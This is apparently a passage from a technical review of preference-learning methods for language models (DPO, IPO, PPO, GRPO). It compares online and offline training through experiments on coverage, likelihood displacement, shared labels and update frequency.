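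Tajwar and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. Fresher samples again led to higher rewards for two online methods. They expect real preferences to resemble the harder length tasks, because people tend to prefer responses much longer than those in a typical reference policy's training data. If so, some of the benefit of online sampling in ordinary chat training may come from length alone.

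### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Policy Q gives the preferred response A less probability than the reference policy did. This is common in real DPO training, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses goes down even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Displacement is harmless if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

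The researchers first made training lower the probability of a preferred response in the simplest setting. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and each response was one token. They trained on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability shifted harmlessly to variants such as "yes".

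The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. The network computes a hidden representation $h$ of the text so far, and each possible next token has a vector $W$ of its own. The token's score is the inner product of the two. One part of a DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which changes the score of any other token $z$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle.$$

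Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and the first represents how affirmative the word is. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 1) and "Yes" (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 0), because what the two words share cancels out. A move in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

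Full-length responses add a dependence on hidden representations throughout the text. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for a preference pair,

$$\big\langle H_{\text{chosen}},\; H_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle - \big\| H_{\text{chosen}} \big\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the sum of the hidden representations along a response. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

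In their most worrying experiment, they used DPO to try to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train, and used a judge model to mark refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

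The training pairs in this experiment came from the model itself, so generating data on-policy doesn't prevent displacement. It may make displacement more likely, since a model's own samples tend to resemble each other. An online stage that kept sampling would eventually produce the newly compliant answers, and a judge that favours refusals would give them low scores, but the experiment didn't test this. Refusal rates rose instead when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length. Adding an SFT term that rewards the chosen response also prevented the fall in refusal rates, but produced a smaller improvement.

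Tajwar and colleagues had seen a similar dependence on the data. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm, but the chosen responses became more likely in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. They attribute this partly to the way UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of different strength, which makes the two responses easier to tell apart.

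It is sometimes right for the chosen response's probability to fall. If the data compare a poor answer with a mediocre one, an ideal policy should write neither. Song and colleagues prove that when the reward is a linear function of known features and the data cover those features well, DPO can raise the probability of the best response, which appears in no pair, without raising the probability of any response in the data. Global coverage is therefore too strict as a practical test, because a model that generalises correctly only needs to see enough responses to learn which features matter.

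### Coverage that improves during training

Most theory treats coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes when a developer repeatedly samples a batch of response pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and runs DPO. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target than the old one. Its samples are then more informative about the target, so the next batch reduces the error further.

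They prove this for policies that reweight the reference by an exponential of a linear function of known features. Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, $R$ the limit on how far the target's parameters can be from the reference, and $C$ a coverage coefficient, which is large when the reference policy's samples reveal little about the target. If the true rewards are bounded, and ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

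$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

With $R = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 10{,}000$, offline learning needs about a million comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs about 40,000, in four batches of 10,000. Poor coverage means both need many comparisons at the start, because the first batch can only come from the reference policy. In offline learning, poor coverage also increases the number of comparisons needed for every gain in precision, so $C$ multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$. The offline figure is a lower bound for the worst case and applies to any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference policy, including one that fits a reward model.

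The theorem tells us only a limited amount about online stages after DPO because its on-policy learner receives new, accurate preference labels for every batch. Its advantage therefore fits the new-judgements reading. If a reward model supplies the labels instead, the policy converges on the reward model's preferences, including its errors.

Kim and colleagues also propose a version that finishes in two rounds and whose data requirement doesn't depend on $C$. Half the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated before training to make the comparisons as informative as possible. This suggests that careful selection of offline responses could recover much of the benefit. But the calculation has to cover every prompt and response, so it isn't yet practical for language models.

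In the first experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for both on-policy and offline DPO. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the pairs from the first round, stopped improving early and then got worse. However, the on-policy run received five times as many labelled pairs.

The second experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 32.0%. Three offline passes of DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Fresh data therefore added about four points for the same number of passes. The offline model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%), and on ARC, a set of school science questions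 (65.6% against 64.5%). These results fit the theory, but they only measure performance, so they don't show that better coverage caused the gain.

### Changing the loss and staying offline

Some of the trouble with unseen responses comes from DPO's particular loss, and a developer can change the loss without sampling from the policy during training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, do so with a method called EXPO. One version fits the preference pairs without a reference policy in the loss, then adds a separate penalty,

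$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

This penalty reverses the usual order of the two policies, so the developer can estimate it from unlabeled responses that the reference policy generated in advance. In the example with A, B and C, the penalty is 0.41 for P and 1.77 for Q, so it separates P from Q as well as HyPO does, and it does so entirely offline.

EXPO's KL divergence penalizes responses that the reference almost never writes much less than the usual KL divergence does. Suppose a policy gives 90% of its probability to a response that had a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference, and scales everything else down to a tenth. The usual KL divergence is about 41, but EXPO's is only 2.3, because it is averaged over the reference's own samples. Those samples don't include that response, so EXPO's divergence reflects only the drop in the probability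 of everything else.

Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO and a broad family of similar losses can't preserve the reference policy on prompts where it is already ideal while improving it on others. An ideal policy, in their sense, produces responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO with a very small $\lambda$ recovered those probabilities, while DPO put nearly all the probability on the most preferred response. When the penalty is small, the KL-regularised objective itself rewards concentrating on the best response, so PPO would do the same, and the difference isn't a defect of offline training. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, EXPO had a higher win rate than DPO.

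A more recent paper, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), adds one response per prompt that is not in the preference data. Before training, the reference model generates this response by always choosing its most likely next token, and the response is stored. The loss is DPO's plus a penalty on the stored response's probability. The penalty applies only while the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, and it grows with the size of the mistake. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects such mistakes, so the penalty could remain active on many pairs throughout training.

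Sun compared it with ordinary DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and AlphaDPO, on AlpacaEval 2.0. The figures are length-corrected win rates.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| SimPO | 44.0% | 73.1% |
| AlphaDPO | 41.5% | 74.9% |
| DPO with Sun's penalty | 46.4% | 78.2% |

The form of the penalty matters, since an alternative that directly lowers the probability of each token in the stored answer scored 41.4% with the Llama model, slightly worse than DPO alone. The method also assumes that the reference model's top answer deserves a penalty, although no judge has compared it with another answer. Sun acknowledges that some of these answers may be good. The reported settings are the ones that scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0 itself, which probably inflates the result.

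Even so, 46.4% is close to the 45.4% that Kim and colleagues reached on the same benchmark after three on-policy rounds starting from the same Llama model. The two experiments used different training data and tuning, so we can't tell from them which approach is better. They do show that a gain over plain offline DPO doesn't necessarily require online training.

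## Experiments that give both methods the same judgements

When online training beats offline DPO on the same comparisons, the cause could be poor coverage, a less accurate implicit reward, or a model that ranks answers better than it writes them. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested explanations like these in experiments that gave both methods the same labels. Two other groups compared PPO with DPO on shared data that year, using models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and more familiar benchmarks.

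### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on the original labels, had it relabel every pair, and treated its judgements as the truth. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a proxy preference model the same size as the policy learned from those pairs and then labelled fresh pairs of responses from the policy.

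Both arms minimised the same loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation):

$$\Big(\beta\,\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2, \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

DPO uses the same gap $\Delta$, but its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond that. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, where the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference policy. Tang and colleagues chose IPO over PPO because IPO works equally well on stored and fresh responses, so the two arms could differ only in where the responses came from.

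Tang and colleagues then used the gold model to compare each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, which they had trained online against the gold model. They plotted win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model throughout training. The win rates of both online and offline policies rose and then fell, as expected from over-optimisation. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often.

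Gao and colleagues advise against comparing different methods by KL divergence, so the peaks are more informative. The online peak was higher on all four datasets, by a large margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and training length for the offline arm and pooled the results, while the online arm used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned for summarisation.

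This is nearly a clean comparison on the same labels, except that the proxy model compares the two responses together, whereas an implicit reward scores each one separately. The prompts also came from the training data, so the experiment measures how well the policies answer familiar prompts and doesn't show how well the preferences they learned generalize to new ones.

### The same data in a different order

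Tang and colleagues saved the stream of labelled pairs from an online run and confirmed that an offline run on it, in the original order, reproduces the online run almost exactly. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline again. The shuffled pairs cover exactly the same responses as the online run, but on most datasets they improved offline training very little. Performance dropped only when shuffling moved the pairs far from their original positions.

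The result also counts against the simplest version of the extraction reading, in which offline training lacks only better judgements. The proxy model had labelled every pair in the shuffled dataset, so the offline policy learned from the same judgements of the same responses as the online policy, yet it did not catch up. Because the pairs were shuffled, though, the offline policy had to learn, before it had changed much, from pairs that much later versions of the model wrote.

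The exception was Chatbot Arena, where offline training on the shuffled data came close to the online result, so coverage may have been most of the problem there.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss called Best-of-2, which ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the chosen one. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training was as good or slightly better. But with this loss, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. The order of the pairs therefore seems to matter mainly when a loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Lowering the probability of responses that the current policy hardly ever writes does little to improve its answers, and may shift probability to worse ones.

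Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same small proxy model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed, but the online policies generally kept their lead. On two of the three datasets in this test, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled data shrank much faster. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference for present-day models, which are often larger still, than it did in the main experiment.

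### Better responses and closer responses

Offline training might also do badly because the responses in the dataset are poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the finished online policies, which had high win rates, and labelled them with the gold model. The offline policy therefore trained on better responses and more accurate labels than the online policy had learned from. Yet it improved only slightly on the SFT model, and its win rate stayed low.

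In theory, the best policy under the IPO loss should improve on whichever policy generated the data. This assumes the data could contain any response, but a policy at the end of training generates only a narrow range of responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why the prediction failed here.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. Both findings could be true if good responses help only when they are not too far from what the model already writes.

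In another test that points the same way, Tang and colleagues paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy after 800 training steps. Offline training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs from the policies at 800 and 4,000 steps, even though those pairs contained better responses. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses didn't help on its own. But the pairs with an SFT response had no clear advantage over the original dataset, probably because the SFT model had trained on that dataset's responses and so already wrote similar ones.

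Responses from the starting model therefore seem to help offline training when the alternative is data from much later policies. A developer whose dataset came from unrelated models might benefit more from adding these responses, but each new pair would need a label. In this test the gold model supplied the labels, so the comparison no longer holds the judgements fixed.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

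Tang and colleagues asked whether offline policies write worse answers because they rank answers less accurately than the proxy model. The proxy reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The proxy also ranked pairs from the online run more accurately than both the offline and the online policies, although its accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the original data.

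But the online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked the dataset's pairs less accurately. They agreed with the gold model on about 50% of pairs, no better than guessing, while the offline policies agreed on 60% to 70%. Even among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to win rate. Poor ranking of the dataset's pairs therefore doesn't explain why the offline policies wrote worse answers here. This fits a warning from Lanchantin and colleagues that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

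A model can write better answers while ranking them no better than chance, because online training uses only responses that the policy currently writes. Once the policy learns to favour one kind of answer over another, it stops writing the worse kind, and the next batch contains different comparisons. Training doesn't reward it for still ranking the old pairs correctly. An offline policy sees the same pairs throughout training and can rank them correctly while making both responses less likely. The probability of the chosen responses fell in both arms, but it fell more in the offline one.

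This evidence is limited because the offline policies were tested on pairs they had already trained on. Their 60% to 70% accuracy shows how well they fitted that data, but not how well they would rank new answers. When Tang and colleagues tested policies on pairs of answers the policies themselves had generated, neither the offline nor the online policies did significantly better than chance.

That fits poorly with the generation reading, in which a DPO model can already identify the better of its possible answers. However, Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on samples of 64 to 256 pairs, with standard errors of roughly three to six percentage points, so they could have missed a weak ability. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, DPO models also improved their win rate by choosing among their own summaries. Overall, Tang and colleagues' results fit a mixture of extraction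 and generation. The proxy model was better than the policies at judging newly written answers, but its judgements helped the policy most when they covered answers it was writing at the time.

### PPO and DPO on dialogue

Xu, Fu and colleagues compared the methods on a more standard task in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and scored the results with a reward model that neither method had trained against. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

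They also ran an iterative version of DPO, which samples new responses from the model and has a learned reward model label them. It scored 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Iterative DPO therefore achieved most of PPO's advantage on this measure while keeping the DPO loss.

Tuning PPO explains little of the gap on dialogue. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised PPO's score from 0.706 to 0.718, a gain of about a tenth of its lead over DPO. The same changes helped much more on programming problems. On the easiest problems in the APPS benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6%, the baseline PPO model 18.0% and the tuned PPO model 44.4%. The reward there came from running test cases, so these results aren't evidence about how well either method learns preferences, but they show how easily a poor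 PPO run could make DPO look better.

A weak reward model can have the same effect. In one experiment in the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a reward model built on a small GPT-2 model and trained for only three passes over the data.

### How much better data helps DPO

Xu and colleagues also trained on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They counted the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 7B model trained to follow general instructions, and used separate evaluation models to measure the share of safe responses and to score helpfulness.

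| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

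The gap in safety between plain DPO and PPO is 44 percentage points. A better starting model and stricter filtering closed 40 of those points without any online training. The extra SFT helped because the original SFT data was very different from the preference data. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe probably helped because DPO had been learning from them to favour an unsafe answer over a worse one.

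The last filtering step removed pairs of two safe responses, the only pairs in which the label reflected helpfulness. Without them, DPO had nothing to learn helpfulness from, and its helpfulness score dropped by more than five points. The DPO result in the paper's main SafeRLHF comparison has exactly the same scores as this model, so PPO's large lead in helpfulness there is weak evidence about the effect of online training.

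PPO still has an advantage in the fairer comparisons. After the same extra SFT, DPO trained without the pairs of two unsafe responses reached 80.8% safety and a helpfulness score of 2.46, while PPO reached 99.6% and 4.47. No version of DPO in the table matches PPO on both measures. After two rounds of training on its own responses, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but still much less helpful.

### A smaller gap across many benchmarks

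Ivison, Wang and colleagues tested whether PPO's advantage holds across datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started both methods from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and gave each the same comparisons, up to 60,908 per dataset. For PPO, they used the same prompts and a reward model of the same size. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

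| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, by a small but statistically significant 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On UltraFeedback, averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, which equals the average gain from switching to PPO.

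The team tuned DPO's settings in pilot experiments on two of the datasets, then used one configuration throughout. Tuning separately for each dataset might have narrowed this small gap, though it could also have helped PPO.

Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as coding and reasoning, where PPO gained most, leading DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through problems step by step, which may explain the reasoning gain. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but that lead came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on safety on average. PPO was 2.5 points worse than DPO on truthfulness and about level on instruction following as a whole.

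Of the 11 benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 comes closest to measuring preferences. PPO led on it by an average of 3.4 points after correction for length. This is better evidence than the overall average that PPO learned more about preferences, although it comes from a single AI judge.

Better reward models didn't reliably widen PPO's lead. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0% to 79.8%, but the resulting policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback picked much better answers from sets of 16, but the policy trained with it using PPO averaged only 62.8, with most of the gain in grade-school mathematics. Adding unlabelled maths and coding prompts, which PPO can use but DPO cannot, didn't improve the average.

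The gap also appeared with a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, and PPO with a reward model of equal size scored 64.9. On instruction following, DPO scored 50.4 and PPO 56.0. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as better in this experiment, but the reported scores are higher for PPO.

### Whether the gap has held

Later evidence is mixed. Swamy and colleagues still found a gap between online and offline training on summaries in 2025, but few newer experiments give both methods exactly the same labels. More often, both methods use the same ready-made reward model or automatic score, which keeps the standard of judgement the same but gives the online method many more labels.

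*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compares DPO on a fixed set of counselling responses with DPO on the model's own responses. Training on its own responses gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a consistently higher win rate, but the 8-billion-parameter model only matched its best checkpoint from the fixed data. Win rate rose and then fell during training on the fixed data, so stopping at the right time closed the gap for the larger model. The model's own responses came from a single round of sampling, so the smaller model's gain didn't require continuous online training.

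*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result. The same external reward model labelled responses for offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes online DPO's weaker result to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and a badly tuned online run could also produce low scores.

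*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) also found little difference in search results between online and offline training. It compares GRPO, an online method, with GR-DPO, an offline method that builds preference pairs by comparing rewards within a group of responses. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter SFT model. GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several goals. When the reward was a single measure of search quality, GRPO achieved a higher reward, but the search results were similar. Because the reward measures search performance, the experiment is better evidence about optimisation than about human preferences.

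The effect of model size is also unclear. In the counselling experiment, fresh responses helped the smaller model more. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) finds the reverse for grade-school mathematics. At 0.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO solved 32.5% of problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion, it solved 58.0%, compared with about 50% for DPO, because the larger model produced enough correct answers to learn from. On three general reasoning benchmarks, however, all the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models had average scores within half a point of each other.

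## How often the model must generate new answers

In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO closed most of the gap to PPO while keeping the DPO loss. If that result holds more widely, the benefit comes from training on newly generated responses, regardless of which loss is used, and the practical question is how often the model must generate new ones.

### Online DPO with an AI judge

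Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for online DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Their policy was a very small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. At each step, this model generated two responses to a prompt, a large PaLM 2 model chose the better one, and an ordinary DPO update followed. They trained the offline model with DPO on existing human comparisons. They repeated the summarisation experiment with the IPO and SLiC losses, and human raters compared the resulting models.

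| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |

The gain appeared with all three losses, so it isn't specific to DPO. The online DPO model wrote longer responses, but raters scored its summaries higher than the other models' summaries of similar length.

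However, the two arms had different judges. People labelled the offline data and a language model much larger than the policy labelled the online data, so the result fits the new-judgements reading. When Guo and colleagues used smaller judges for the summaries, online DPO lost its advantage. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, it beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large judge, 47% with a smaller one, and 36% with one the same size as the policy, so fresh responses didn't make up for weaker judgements. On helpfulness, though, online DPO won 59% of the time even with a judge smaller than the policy.

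Guo and colleagues also compared the losses more directly by running online DPO with the same fixed reward model as their reinforcement learning baseline, and online DPO beat the baseline. But online DPO with the fixed reward model won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with the large PaLM 2 judge, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal in these tests.

### From offline to online in steps

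Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the training responses have to be. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. For maths, they used about 260,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection and rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts at each.

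| Training | Writer updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The results in the last four rows are too close to tell apart. Updating the answer-generating model every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit of online training, and GRPO did no better than DPO.

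For instruction following, they trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They evaluated the models on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (with length correction) and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Writer updated | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
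|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores 30 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval, a much wider gap than in maths. Online DPO scores higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard, so neither loss is clearly better. The paper also reports each benchmark with the other judge, but two of its tables assign those scores to different benchmarks.

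The evidence that semi-online training matches online training is weaker here. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 12 points higher than offline DPO. Updating every 10 steps gave only about 5 of those points, while updating every 5 steps gave nearly all of them. Updating every 100 steps made training unstable. The model went through the set of only 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, so it made about three passes between updates. Responses also grew longer during online and semi-online training, because the reward model favours length. Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for this when choosing checkpoints, but that can't remove every effect of the reward model's biases.

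If semi-online DPO matches GRPO, the gain requires neither reinforcement learning nor new responses at every step. Offline DPO seems to lack responses from a model that has already improved, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that an offline policy learns less from an online run's pairs when they are out of order. A developer who sees a gain from adding GRPO after DPO might therefore have got much the same result from several more rounds of DPO.

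The result doesn't show where any extra preference knowledge came from. All the instruction-following runs used the same reward model, so no run had a more accurate one. But the online and semi-online runs could use it to rate improved answers, while the offline run only had ratings of the starting model's answers.

A later training stage can seem to teach preferences when it hasn't. In another experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues took the model they had trained online on WildChat and trained it further on maths, with correctness as the only reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 and its Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 62.3. The maths stage contained no preference judgements, so it can't have added any knowledge of them. The researchers suspect that the chat benchmarks include enough maths and coding prompts for better reasoning to raise the score. Some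 of the gain may also have been recovery, since training on WildChat had lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and the maths stage then raised it to 54.7.

### What a pair leaves out

GRPO uses every response in a group, while online DPO usually keeps two. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 9, 8, 8 and 1. If online DPO pairs the best with the worst, it keeps the 9 and the 1, and its loss uses only which is better. GRPO compares each score with the average of 6.5. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +2.5, +1.5, +1.5 and −5.5, so training makes the two runners-up more likely as well. If the scores had been 9, 2, 2 and 1, the average would be 3.5 and GRPO would make the runners-up less likely, but the DPO pair would be the same.

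When answers are simply right or wrong, the pair loses less. Let $p$ be the share of correct responses in a group, $g_{\text{right}}$ the average gradient of the log-probability of the correct responses, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ the same average for the incorrect ones. For fresh samples, and leaving out the KL penalty and the divisions by length and standard deviation, GRPO moves the policy in the direction

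$$p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

DPO on a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect response moves it, on average, in the direction

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

as long as the policy is still close to the reference policy. The two losses therefore pull the same way on each prompt and differ in how much weight each prompt gets. GRPO gives most weight to prompts that the model solves about half the time. If 4 of 8 responses are correct, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and if only 1 is correct, it is 0.11. DPO treats both prompts equally. The resemblance fades as the policy moves away from the reference, because DPO then gives less weight to pairs it already ranks correctly.

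*How Much Online RL is Enough?* (Verma and Ravindran, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that GRPO with groups of two answers is equivalent to a contrastive loss like DPO's. When one answer in the group is right and the other is wrong, the two form a preference pair.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that using the responses DPO discards made little difference. Their GroupDPO loss pairs every correct response with every incorrect one, which gives 15 pairs if 3 of 8 responses are correct. It performed about as well as training on a single random pair. Combining it with GRPO's loss didn't help either, and neither did giving GRPO more than 8 responses per prompt. These tests all used maths problems, where training on a random pair already moves the model in the right direction on average. The result may not hold for open-ended requests, where the responses ranked between the best and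 worst carry more information.

Lanchantin and colleagues also had to skip about half of their maths prompts in each batch because the answers were all right or all wrong. *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO described in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), addresses this problem by sampling until the batch contains enough groups with both right and wrong answers. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues recommend generating many responses and training on only some of them, because responses are easy to generate in parallel, while updating the policy takes much more memory and communication. They report that training on a well-chosen subset preserves learning quality.

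### A short online phase before offline DPO

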